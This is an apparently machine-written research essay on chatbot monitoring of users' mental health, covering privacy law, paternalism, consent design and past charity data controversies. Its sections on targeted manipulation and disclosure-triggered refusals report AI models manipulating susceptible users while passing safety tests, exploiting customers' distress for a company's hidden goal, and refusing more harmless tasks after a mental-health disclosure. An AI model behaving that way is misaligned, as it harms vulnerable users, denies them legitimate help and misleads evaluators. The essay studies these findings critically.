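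Virginia's SB 796, one of two bills the legislature sent to JCOTS for study, would have gone much further than California. It would have required operators to identify users who were becoming emotionally dependent and to reduce the risk. If a user showed signs of a mental health crisis, the operator would also have had to try to notify emergency services within 24 hours.

That last requirement is hard to defend because screening for a rare condition can produce more false alarms than correct reports. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a service with 500,000 weekly users and a detector as accurate as Sona's was in testing would have to report about 4,000 people in a week, and about 3,250 of them would be false alarms. Human review could remove many of these, but the bill's summary in the JCOTS report doesn't mention any.

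## Surveillance and the misuse of inferred vulnerability

A company that infers a state such as "possible mania" can store it, share it, or use it for something other than safety, so the inference can harm someone long after the conversation ends. Two crisis charities have had to abandon projects that reused people's messages, and in experiments language models have exploited vulnerable users. The worry that monitoring stops people from confiding in chatbots is reasonable, but there is less direct evidence for it.

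### From a conversation to a record

Some people object to a company searching private conversations for signs of danger. The company can reply that its servers already have to process every message for the chatbot to answer.

That reply doesn't address another objection, that monitoring can create a health record that didn't exist before. For example, a user might write that they slept three hours and have never felt better, and a file would then link their account to possible mania. The user never mentioned mania, may not know about the label, and can't correct it without seeing it. The label is also easier to misuse than the conversation, because anyone with access to the database can quickly list every user who has it.

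One way to separate these objections is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which judges each flow of information by the norms of the setting in which a person shared it. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to chatbots. A user writes to get a reply. The purpose changes when software searches the message for risk, the reader changes when staff review it, and both change again if police receive it and prosecutors use it as evidence. On this view, each step needs its own justification, so a company can't defend the later ones by saying it already had the conversation. Cheon and colleagues acknowledge that their starting point, that a company should use conversations only to reply, is a moral choice and not a finding about what users expect.

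Companies reveal little about where these records go. OpenAI keeps its safety summaries for a limited time, but doesn't say in the announcement who can read them. It also says it may explore similar methods for biology and cyber safety, so a system designed for people in crisis could end up recording suspicions of biological or cyber misuse too.

Disclosure of conversations to the police is better documented. Cheon and colleagues read 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. OpenAI's safety notice limits its police reports to cases of imminent harm to others, but its privacy policy allows it to share data with governments to protect rights and property, and neither document states which takes priority. The other five companies' documents don't rule out sending a self-harm conversation to the police. None of the six companies promises to tell users after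 reporting them. These documents show only what the companies allow themselves to do, and they may do much less in practice.

A report can also lead to a prosecution. In September 2026, Florida authorities arrested a woman on a charge of making written threats after Anthropic reported her messages to Claude, in which she allegedly said she would attack the sheriff's office. US law restricts the use of addiction-treatment records against patients in criminal cases. Cheon and colleagues propose a similar barrier for chatbots, in which a judge would decide whether prosecutors may punish a user for the reported conversation itself.

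Inferences about a user's state can also appear in civil lawsuits. The Raine family's complaint cites the confidence scores that OpenAI's software allegedly gave Adam's messages. Those stored scores may help the family hold the company to account, which is an argument for keeping some records.

### Two charities that reused people's messages

In October 2014, the British helpline charity Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, a free Twitter tool that emailed subscribers when someone they followed posted a phrase that suggested distress. The people who wrote the tweets received no notice and could not refuse. Many Twitter users with mental health problems objected, partly because they might have to censor themselves in a place where they found support and because a bully could subscribe as easily as a friend. Samaritans suspended the tool after nine days, closed it permanently in March 2015,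 and deleted its data.

In a letter reproduced in Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015), the UK's data protection regulator disagreed with Samaritans' argument that privacy wasn't an issue because the tweets were public. Radar stored the flagged tweets and counted how often it had flagged each person, and the regulator thought it highly likely that some of this was sensitive health information. An email from Samaritans also carried more weight than the tweet alone, even if the person who wrote the tweet was in no distress. Press reports suggested that only 4% of alerts were genuine. The regulator concluded that Radar risked causing distress and was unlikely to comply with the law, although it knew of no complaints that anyone had suffered damage.

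This is a useful precedent for the objection to new records, because the regulator upheld that objection even though anyone could read the original messages. A chatbot company can more easily warn its users and ask for consent, but it also draws conclusions from conversations that people expect to be private.

In 2016, the website of Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose volunteers support people by text message, promised that the charity would never share data for commercial use. The promise had disappeared by July 2017. In January 2018, the charity licensed conversations, with identifying details removed, to Loris.ai, a for-profit company that made customer-service software and had the same chief executive. This timeline comes from Reierson (2024), *Commentary on "Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships"*. Reierson is a former volunteer and a critic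 of the charity, but he bases the timeline on archived web pages and public records.

Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022, and the charity ended it within days. According to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*, the charity said it had fully anonymised the data and that every texter had consented, because an automatic reply sent them the terms of service. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, questioned whether that was meaningful consent from someone in crisis. EPIC, an American privacy group, argued that commercial use was unethical however thoroughly the charity had anonymised the messages.

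Crisis Text Line later ended its deal with Loris. *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* says that the charity asked Loris to delete the data and added a plain summary to its own terms. Texters can now ask the charity to delete their conversations by sending the word "DELETE". But its *Privacy Policy* (2026) still allows it to share anonymised data "for any reason", which leaves room for other deals, and to keep that data indefinitely. The charity may keep identifying information for up to seven years, and it can't take back what it has already shared.

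Anonymisation protects people from being identified, but it doesn't address the objection of someone who never wanted data from their worst night to help a company sell software. A promise on a website is also weak protection if the site's owner can remove it a year and a half later.

### What the law covers

European law has become stricter since Samaritans Radar. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, defines health data to include information that reveals a person's mental health. Article 9 prohibits companies from processing it unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is the most obvious exception for a chatbot company. Another covers protecting someone's life, but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, which most people typing to a chatbot are not.

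The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that Article 9 covers sensitive facts that can be deduced from other data. In 2024 it ruled that online orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even if it is only probable that the customer will take them. A label of "possible psychosis" would therefore very likely count as health data, even if the company called it a guess. People also have rights to see, correct and delete their data, subject to exceptions. Companies must assess the risks before processing health data on a large scale, a step the regulator could only recommend to Samaritans.

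The EU AI Act's rules on emotion recognition don't cover a system that reads only words, because the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines distinguish what a person types from how they type it, since keystroke patterns can be biometric. A chatbot's voice mode could fall under the rules if it inferred distress from the user's tone of voice. Even then, the Act bans emotion recognition only at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety uses.

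Another ban in the Act does apply to text. It prohibits AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort a person's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A lasting psychiatric condition could qualify as a disability, but temporary distress might not.

HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, covers healthcare providers, insurers, data clearinghouses and their contractors. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) note in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* that most chatbot platforms fall outside it, though many users believe it protects them. Even if HIPAA did cover them, it would permit disclosures to the police to prevent a serious and imminent threat. The Stored Communications Act also lets providers disclose messages voluntarily in life-threatening emergencies, although whether it covers chatbot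 companies is unsettled.

Where HIPAA does not apply, the Federal Trade Commission can still act against companies that deceive customers or treat them unfairly. In 2023 it required BetterHelp, an online counselling service, to pay $7.8 million over allegations that it had shared customers' health information with Facebook and other companies for advertising after promising to keep it private. Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act explicitly covers health information that a company infers with an algorithm. Under the act, a company needs consent to collect such information for anything beyond the service the customer requested, and a separate signed authorisation to sell it.

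Inferred health data could therefore realistically reach advertisers. It is more speculative that the data would reach insurers or employers. American health insurers generally can't charge people more for a psychiatric history, but life and disability insurers often can. Employers can't legally discriminate against a qualified worker because of a psychiatric disability, but an applicant who never learns about a label has little chance of challenging it.

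### Would people stop confiding?

If people expect a chatbot to report them, some may stop mentioning suicide, and then neither the monitor nor the chatbot can respond to it. Many people already hide such thoughts. In *Non-disclosing youth*, a survey of young people who had thought about suicide in the past year and had access to a mental health professional, 39% hadn't told that professional. *Characterizing Silence* lists avoiding hospital among the reasons people hide suicidal thoughts. According to *A Matter of Trust*, minors who worry that a doctor will tell their parents are more reluctant to seek care, and even a brief conversation about confidentiality seems to make them more willing to talk.

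This is good evidence that people think about the consequences before confiding in a professional. The evidence about monitoring by software is less direct. Cheon and colleagues cite studies showing that after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government in 2013, traffic to privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell, as did searches for terms that people thought might attract official attention. Those studies recorded real behaviour, but they covered looking up information rather than asking for help.

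For chatbots, the closest evidence comes from surveys. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had turned to a chatbot for comfort or advice. Most were already in care, and their most common reason for using AI was that they didn't want to burden other people. The more acute their problems, the less they wanted a chatbot to escalate a crisis. If monitoring does silence people, it may silence those in the most danger first. But the survey asked about preferences, which don't show how many people would hold back. Reported suicidal intent among ResourceBot's users didn't fall over the study, which is some evidence against a large effect, at least when the only consequence is an automated message.

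How much silence would cancel out the benefit of an alert? Suppose that a good reply to someone who confides is worth *R* on average, that an alert adds *A*, and that the prospect of alerts silences a share *c* of the people who would have confided. If those people get no help elsewhere, alerts do more good than harm when

(1 − c)(R + A) > R

which rearranges to

c < A ÷ (R + A)

If the reply is worth four times what the alert adds, the policy does more harm than good once it silences more than 20% of people. Better replies lower that limit, because each person who stays silent then loses more. Nobody has measured *c*, the share silenced, for a chatbot, so neither side has settled the matter.

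### Learning whom to exploit

A company could use a vulnerability detector to choose whom to protect or whom to exploit. A chatbot may also learn to exploit vulnerable people without a separate detector. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users discussed temptations such as drug use with a chatbot therapist. Susceptible users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in, while the others rewarded it for sound advice. Background details hinted at which users were susceptible, for instance by implying that someone was gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot.

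Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour while still advising everyone else appropriately. Average results can easily hide this, because a chatbot that fails all the susceptible users and nobody else still gives good advice to 98% of users. In standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the manipulative models often scored no worse than before training.

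Adding ordinary safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved the models' scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter problematic conversations out of the training data worked better, but sometimes taught the chatbot subtler manipulation. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad advice, so the experiment can't show how common this behaviour is in real products. But the incentive does seem to exist, since Sharma and colleagues found that real users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked disempowering them.

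A newer experiment tested whether models would exploit customers on a company's instructions. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models the role of customer-service assistant in 540 invented situations, each with two options. They first recorded which option a model recommended by default, then told it to promote the other one. In one case, an airline customer short of money had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. The assistant recommended the refund every time until the researchers told it to promote the voucher. It then cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

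Each customer message also had a matching version that stated the opposite, such as that money was not an issue. The researchers measured targeting as

targeting = (V₁ − V₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

where *V* is the rate at which replies used the customer's situation to push the option when the customer was vulnerable, *C* is the same rate for the matching customer, and the subscripts mean with (1) and without (0) the hidden goal. A positive result means that the goal increased exploitation more for vulnerable customers.

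| Models and instructions | Targeting of distress (percentage points) | Targeting of money worries (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nine open models, told to promote the option | 6.7 | 10.4 |
| Nine open models, also offered points for success | 11.6 | 15.8 |
| Newest Gemini model, told to promote the option | 19.4 | 21.6 |

Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the company's option, and 12 exploited users' distress or money worries to do it. They typically offered anxious customers emotional relief and told those short of money that the cost was a saving. The exceptions show that developers can prevent this. GPT-6.1-sol almost never followed the hidden goal. GPT-5.4-mini promoted it in about a third of replies, but it exploited money worries less often than it exploited the opposite statement.

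The study also gives a good reason for monitors to read both sides of a conversation. Jiang and colleagues replaced the customer's disclosure with its opposite and left the reply unchanged. In 4,226 cases, this changed whether the reply counted as exploitative. For those cases, a detector that read only the reply did no better than chance, while one that read both messages was right 96.1% of the time. As in the sleep example, the reply can't be judged without knowing what the user said, but here a company profits from what the customer disclosed. The more accurate detector needed that disclosure but no stored profile of the customer.

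The researchers measured only what assistants wrote in single exchanges and did not track what customers did afterward. The customers also volunteered their troubles. A company that stored inferences about customers' states could give the assistant the same opportunity even when a customer had said nothing about money or distress that day.

### Technical safeguards and their limits

Deleting an inferred state quickly leaves less for advertisers, hackers or prosecutors to obtain. But the protection is weak if the company keeps the conversation, because it can rerun the detector and recreate the label. A court can also override a deletion schedule. In May 2025, a judge in The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and the obligation lasted until September. Short retention can also make dependence harder to detect, since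 it can take weeks to show, and can erase records that families may later need to prove that a company ignored warnings.

Kwesi and colleagues asked 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support how various privacy controls would affect their willingness to confide. The options to delete a conversation or a whole account had the most positive effect. Still, some participants doubted that deletion would also remove what the company had inferred, and about one in six thought no control offered real protection.

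A company can also keep inferred states away from advertising and personalisation. OpenAI says its safety summaries aren't meant for general personalisation, but outsiders can't check how the company separates them. The chatbot itself also has to receive the inferred state if that information is to improve its reply. When another business deploys that chatbot, a safety note about the user's distress could end up in the same instructions as a sales target. Separation also would not have stopped the model that Williams and colleagues trained from picking out susceptible users, because it did so from the conversation itself. To prevent that, developers have to change what they reward in training.

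Processing on the user's device would keep the label out of the company's database. But the most capable chatbots run on company servers, so the conversation would leave the device anyway. A partner or parent could also see a label stored on a phone, and several of Kwesi and colleagues' participants worried more about people at home than about distant hackers. If the device automatically reported high scores, the user would gain little from local processing. Local processing also did least to make participants willing to confide. Their odds of giving it a higher rating were a quarter of those for deleting a conversation, partly because many didn't understand it. One thought it meant continuing the chat on another device.

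Measuring harm in aggregate avoids individual records almost entirely. Sharma and colleagues did this with conversations users had submitted as feedback, and found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. They couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people giving feedback had changed. Even so, a company can investigate such a trend and fix its chatbot without identifying any users.

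Privacy rules did limit the researchers to single transcripts, though. Aggregate measurement also can't help a particular person, because a company has to identify a user before it can contact, for example, the user's sister.

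## When protecting a user overrides the user's own choices

A chatbot company can most easily justify overriding a user's choices in a suicidal crisis, where the danger is immediate and the person may feel differently within days. The justification is weaker for dependence and unusual beliefs, because people don't agree on when these become harmful. In 2025, users of ChatGPT and Claude complained that the companies were treating ordinary adults as if they were ill. Anthropic has since told Claude to be much more careful about judging a user's mental state.

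### Soft and hard paternalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* suggests that an act is paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because the person acting believes it will benefit them. A helpline banner arguably doesn't interfere, because the user can ignore it. Lying to people or withholding information they have a right to does count as interference, so a hidden change to a chatbot can be paternalistic even if it doesn't force anyone to do anything.

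Soft paternalism permits interference only when a choice might be uninformed or involuntary. The encyclopedia uses John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge, whom nobody can warn because he speaks another language. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the danger, and let him cross if he does. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knew, overriding a competent choice. *Hard and Soft Paternalism* (2018) critically assesses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's version, in which soft paternalism applies to "substantially nonvoluntary" choices, so a choice doesn't have to be perfectly free to deserve respect.

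*Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) gives two arguments against overriding people's choices. One is that it tends to do more harm than good in the long run, and the other is that it violates a right to autonomy whatever the results. Trials of chatbot monitoring could help test the first argument, but not the second.

Soft paternalism may require more monitoring than hard paternalism, even though it sounds gentler. A company that limited every user to two hours a day would override many competent choices, but it wouldn't need to infer anything about users' minds. To interfere only with involuntary choices, it would have to work out which users were choosing involuntarily.

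### A crisis, a companion and a belief

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she intends to kill herself tonight. Acute distress can distort judgement, so a soft paternalist has good reason to delay her and find out more. The encyclopedia adds that people who know they could become depressed might all agree in advance to short-term intervention to prevent suicide. A hard paternalist would intervene even if her choice were voluntary. The two views differ over someone with a competent, settled wish to die, but a chatbot can't tell from text whether a user has one. Both therefore support a caring reply and an offer of help. A police visit is harder to justify, particularly when most flags may be false alarms.

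Suppose a man talks to an AI companion every evening. He has a job, knows that the companion is software, and says he is happier than he has been in years. A soft paternalist could make sure he knows that the company may change or withdraw the companion. If he understands this and carries on, soft paternalism gives no further reason to interfere. A hard paternalist could limit his time with the companion, but would have to argue that he is wrong about what is good for him.

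Overriding a companion chatbot user's choices is easier to justify if the chatbot is failing him by his own standards, as when he uses it to feel less lonely and it makes him lonelier. If he just prefers its company, the critic has to reject the goal itself. The OpenAI and MIT trial couldn't settle whether chatbots make people lonelier. Any harm would also be slow, so protecting him could mean interfering for months, whereas a man stopped at an unsafe bridge loses only a few minutes while someone checks that he knows the danger.

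OpenAI looks for exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. The definition is sensible, but applying it requires knowing how the man would otherwise spend his evenings. If he would be watching television alone, the chatbot may not have displaced anyone. OpenAI also isn't neutral in setting this standard, since it can gain from keeping him as a customer and may be sued if he comes to harm.

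The third case is a woman who believes that a hidden intelligence speaks to her through a chatbot. Tom's Guide's *AI isn't gaining consciousness* describes "spiralism", an online movement of people who report similar chatbot conversations about spirals, hidden knowledge and AI consciousness. Her belief combines a factual claim about software with ideas about what gives life meaning. The chatbot's developer knows more than she does about how it produces its text, so soft paternalism supports explaining that process to her, but not steering her away from her spirituality once she has understood the explanation.

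Psychosis can prevent people from recognising that they are ill, so a user's assurance that she has thought her choice through may not be enough. But if the monitor treats her disagreement as another symptom, nothing she says can change its conclusion.

### ChatGPT's unannounced model switches

In early September 2025, OpenAI said it would send conversations involving "acute distress" to models better suited to them. By the end of the month, users had found that ChatGPT was switching models far more often. The Decoder reported on tests by a user called Lex, in which ChatGPT often sent harmless emotional or personal messages to a stricter model. It did the same with questions about its own awareness, so curiosity alone could apparently trigger a switch. Other users reported similar results.

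Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a system that might switch models when conversations touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The switches were temporary and applied to single messages. ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked, but users who didn't suspect a switch would have no reason to ask.

The secrecy angered paying customers who had chosen a particular model. One subscriber, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, complained of "silent overrides" and said adults deserved to choose a model that suited their "risk tolerance". The secrecy also seemed at odds with the principle to "treat our adult users like adults", which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had set out less than two weeks earlier, according to Lex in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's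 GPT Models*.

Soft paternalism could justify a switch for someone in acute distress, whose judgement may be impaired. A switch based on an emotional topic is much harder to justify, because grief or affection doesn't make a person incapable of choosing a chatbot. OpenAI could reply that it never owed anyone an unsafe answer, and that the older GPT-4o, which many of these users preferred, had a record of flattering people. That is a good reason to change the model or withdraw it openly, but not to hide the change. In October, OpenAI listed the rerouting among its safety improvements without mentioning any new notice to users. Trusted Contact, which it launched the following May, does notify users before it involves anyone else.

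### Claude's reminders in long conversations

In long conversations, Anthropic added a hidden reminder of Claude's instructions to the end of a user's message. Fitzgerald writes in *The Long Conversation Problem* that users could read the reminder in Claude's displayed reasoning. It instructed Claude to skip praise, examine the user's theories critically, and avoid reinforcing the user's beliefs if it noticed signs of mania or psychosis. According to Fitzgerald, users felt watched and judged, and some long conversations turned into arguments about the reminder.

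Fitzgerald's article is a polemic based on users' anecdotes, so it can't show how common these reactions were. But Anthropic's published general instructions for Claude from October 2025 contain similar language. Anthropic told Claude to share concerns about a user's mental health "explicitly and openly" and to stay alert for "escalating detachment from reality", even if a conversation began harmlessly. It also explained that Claude might forget its instructions in long conversations. Length is therefore a reasonable trigger for reminding the chatbot of its instructions, but it is poor evidence about the user's mental health, since a long conversation may simply mean that the user is writing a novel.

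Fitzgerald objected that Claude's users could see its intervention, and wants safety mechanisms to work out of sight. That could recreate the complaint of ChatGPT users, who objected that they couldn't see the intervention. The article also recommends explicit consent and ways to opt out, which would address both complaints better than hiding the mechanism.

Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) shows that by November 2025 the company had added a line to Claude's instructions saying that reasonable disagreements with Claude should not count as detachment from reality. This partly answers the worry that a user's disagreement could be treated as a symptom. The instructions also told Claude to avoid condescending assumptions about people's judgement.

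The September 2026 version, in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), went further. It told Claude not to make claims about a user's mental state or name a diagnosis the user hadn't mentioned, and to treat users as capable adults unless it suspected they were minors. Claude still had to avoid reinforcing false beliefs and share its concerns if someone seemed to be experiencing psychosis or mania without realizing it. This is close to soft paternalism, because Claude can offer information and suggest help but leaves the decision to the user. The long-conversation reminder was still in use.

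Anthropic reported that Haiku 4.5's tendency to push back could "feel excessive to the user", so it trained Opus 4.5 to push back less. The company thinks this is probably why Opus corrected course less often than Haiku in its sycophancy test. Making a chatbot less overbearing can therefore make it worse at challenging a false belief.

Even friendly concern can go wrong when the chatbot lacks basic facts, such as the time of day. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Claude kept telling people to go to bed. Some found this thoughtful and others found it annoying, including one who said it often happened at about 8:30 in the morning. The advice is easy to ignore, and it could help someone who is becoming manic.

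### When a user mentions a mental-health condition

Experiments suggest that some models become modestly less helpful after a user discloses a mental-health condition. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, on malicious and harmless versions of 176 tasks from a safety benchmark. Before each task, the model received either no information about the user, a short profile of a project coordinator who liked reading and films, or the same profile with the sentence "I have a mental health condition."

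These are some average scores for completing the harmless tasks:

| Model | No profile | Ordinary profile | Profile with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.3% | 55.7% | 51.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.5% | 50.7% | 44.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.2% | 54.6% | 51.4% |

The ordinary profile lowered these scores by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the mental health disclosure lowered them by another 3 to 6, so most of the drop was unrelated to mental health. GPT-5-mini stayed near 75% in all three conditions. Refusals of harmless tasks also increased, but not all of the disclosure effects remained statistically significant after Yildirim corrected for the number of comparisons. The disclosure often reduced help with malicious tasks too, which suggests that it made some models more cautious in general.

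The harmless tasks were counterparts of malicious ones, so the effect on everyday requests could be smaller. Still, the experiment gives a reason to be careful about telling a chatbot what mental state a user has been inferred to be in. A note about possible mania could lead to worse help with an unrelated task, and the user wouldn't know why. A user who discloses a condition has at least chosen to mention it.

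Refusals can also hurt people who came for support. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental-health support and 21 mental-health professionals. It counted a reply as a refusal if it declined to engage or redirected the conversation in a way that didn't meet the user's expectations. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), professionals rated example refusals at 4.07 and users at 3.64. This is a small gap in a small survey, and both averages are close to neutral.

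Participants expected the refusals to have better effects in the long term (4.07) than in the short term (3.49). That fits the paternalist's hope that people will later be glad someone intervened. But the participants were judging scenarios taken mostly from negative accounts in the news and on Reddit, and nobody measured what happened to the people involved.

### Treating users as patients

Critics object that this kind of monitoring treats customers as patients. A detector's score can also outweigh a user's own explanation. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a safety test for mental-health chatbots, includes treating ordinary experiences as symptoms in its list of harms. In one of its most severe examples, a counsellor portrays the awareness of danger of a person in an abusive situation as an illness, which helps keep them in danger. A monitor could make the same error by classifying a justified fear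 as paranoia.

People's own accounts of dependence complicate this objection. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums about AI risks and chatbot addiction, and used language models to sort them by theme. The largest category, at 38.57%, was difficulty controlling their own use. But the counts in the paper's breakdown add up to only 1,185 posts, so that percentage doesn't seem to be a share of the whole collection.

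Some of these people described a loss of control that could justify soft paternalism, including relapses, compulsive use and distress that continued after they stopped. One had exchanged almost 13,000 messages with a single chatbot. But many had recognised the problem themselves, and described quitting, exercising and seeing other people again. Some said they felt manipulated or abandoned when an update changed their companion's behaviour, so a sudden protective change could cause distress too. Zhu and colleagues note that users often resisted being portrayed as irrational or incapable, even while describing their distress.

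This is useful evidence that people can judge their own dependence, but it comes from people who chose to post about AI's harms. Contented companion users had little reason to join a forum about addiction, and people who didn't recognise their dependence wouldn't have joined either. The study also can't show whether chatbots caused the distress or people used them to cope with it.

Supporters of intervention can reply that a sycophantic chatbot has already undermined the user's autonomy. Shimgekar and colleagues warn that chatbot conversations may reinforce vulnerable people's beliefs instead of encouraging reflection. If a chatbot has spent a month agreeing with a woman that her friends don't understand her, she may prefer the chatbot partly because it flattered her. A soft paternalist could reasonably doubt that this choice is fully informed.

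This is a strong reason to make the chatbot less sycophantic, which doesn't require labeling the woman, but a weaker reason to override her choices afterwards. If a company can always attribute her contentment to manipulation, her own account never counts. It would be fairer to give her honest replies and see whether she still prefers the chatbot, although beliefs encouraged by flattery may persist after it stops.

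### How far clinicians agree

Companies often cite clinicians' advice to justify these decisions, but clinicians disagree about what makes a good reply. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 replies in serious mental-health situations. The reviewers agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Kappa, which corrects for this, is

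κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

OpenAI calls the reliability "fair" but doesn't give the approval rates needed to calculate kappa. If each clinician approved half the replies, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54. If each approved 80%, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be only 0.09 to 0.28.

Experts could disagree about one of OpenAI's sample replies, to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT tells them that this is impossible, offers breathing exercises and suggests professional help, then writes "Let's keep talking" and asks what feels most frightening. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) includes a clinically validated checklist for checking whether a reply to someone with psychosis encourages them to continue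 the conversation or asks more about their beliefs. The checklist makes an exception for helping them reach professional support, but ChatGPT's invitation would probably still count against the reply. Continuing might keep a frightened person in contact until they accept help, but it might also give the delusion more attention.

In OpenAI's automated tests, the updated GPT-5 was rated 97% compliant with the company's desired behaviour in difficult conversations about emotional reliance. This figure can make the standard for a good reply look more settled than it is, because it measures how well the chatbot followed rules that OpenAI wrote with expert advice, not how many clinicians would approve of each reply.

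The disagreement among clinicians matters less in a suicidal crisis, because they can differ over the wording of a reply and still agree that the person needs help. For the man with the companion or the woman with the spiritual belief, clinicians would first have to agree that something was wrong, and OpenAI's agreement figures don't measure whether they would.

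## How consent to monitoring can be designed

Consent to monitoring works best when people give it while they are well, and separately for each thing a company might do with what it finds. Psychiatry has long used a similar approach, in which patients write instructions for their care in a future crisis. Trials suggest that these instructions can reduce compulsory treatment, but that few people write them without help.

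The main difficulty is timing. Someone in a manic episode or a suicidal crisis may be unable to weigh a request for consent, or may refuse because of the condition itself. A few months earlier, the same person could have weighed the request but probably had no reason to open a settings menu. The person with the special mission might gladly have let a chatbot contact their sister if anyone had asked while they were well.

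Signing up for a chatbot is weak evidence that someone consents to monitoring described in its terms of service. Few people read the terms, and those who do can't refuse one clause without giving up the chatbot. A single click would also allow the company both to show a helpline number and to call the police, though many people would accept the first and refuse the second. Crisis Text Line relied on this kind of consent when it shared texters' messages, and critics doubted that someone in crisis could give it. Such consent would also be unlikely to meet the requirements of European law on health data.

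### What people notice

Even a clear notice may not prepare people for what happens. The Sona app had warned participants that a clinician might contact them. Several of the seven people Glasner and colleagues interviewed were still surprised by the contact, including some who remembered the notice. Two had expected an automated message or a number to call, because that is what they thought apps did. Most of the seven welcomed the contact, and one respected the app more because they knew someone was monitoring it.

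So a notice has to be believable as well as visible. One participant wanted a separate page at sign-up, outside the terms of service, saying "we might call you if we think it's necessary". Another suggested telling people how soon to expect a call. These changes would be easy to make, but nobody has tested them, and the suggestions come from a group of seven people whom the researchers paid for an hour's interview. A more convincing notice could also lead more people to hide suicidal thoughts. Glasner and colleagues suggest reserving calls from clinicians for more serious disclosures, which would give people less reason to hide milder ones.

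The first problem with Trusted Contact, ChatGPT's opt-in alert to a friend or relative, is that it is hard to find. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer who had never used ChatGPT created an account in September. The app had her choose a voice but never mentioned Trusted Contact. When she asked about it, the chatbot suggested that she was thinking of another app, and it didn't confirm that the feature existed until a reporter insisted. She was using voice mode, where the feature doesn't work yet. That may explain the chatbot's denial, but it doesn't explain why the app left the feature out of sign-up. ChatGPT had never told the reporter, her editor or several other existing users about it either.

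OpenAI told NPR that adoption was "good" but gave no numbers. It also said ChatGPT may suggest the feature to someone typing about suicidal thoughts. That is late to set it up, because alerts can't begin until the contact accepts the invitation.

The suicide-prevention experts NPR consulted saw some value in the feature, with reservations. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University thought OpenAI should ideally offer it to all users before any emergency. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide-prevention nonprofit, found it simple to set up but thought someone very upset might find it harder. In her organisation's focus groups, people who had lived with suicidal thoughts wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

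Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide-prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, was less sure that a chatbot's suggestion would work. People seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, so they may not want to nominate anyone, particularly if they have never told anyone about their thoughts. A trained clinician can also help someone decide whom to choose. The two views are compatible, because Whiteside's groups already knew they sometimes needed help, while Lockman was describing people who had yet to ask for it.

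### Deciding in advance

A psychiatric advance directive is a document in which someone states, while well, how they want others to treat them in a future mental-health crisis. It can describe their early signs of relapse, what helps them cope, and which treatments they prefer.

*Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of 394 people in France with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder. All had been in hospital against their will within the past year. Half received an advance directive form and an offer of help from a peer worker, someone with personal experience of mental illness and training in supporting others. The control group received information about directives and could write one.

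| Result after 12 months | Offered help | Information only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed a directive | 54.6% | 7.1% |
| Had a compulsory admission | 27.0% | 39.9% |
| Had any psychiatric admission | 35.7% | 39.9% |

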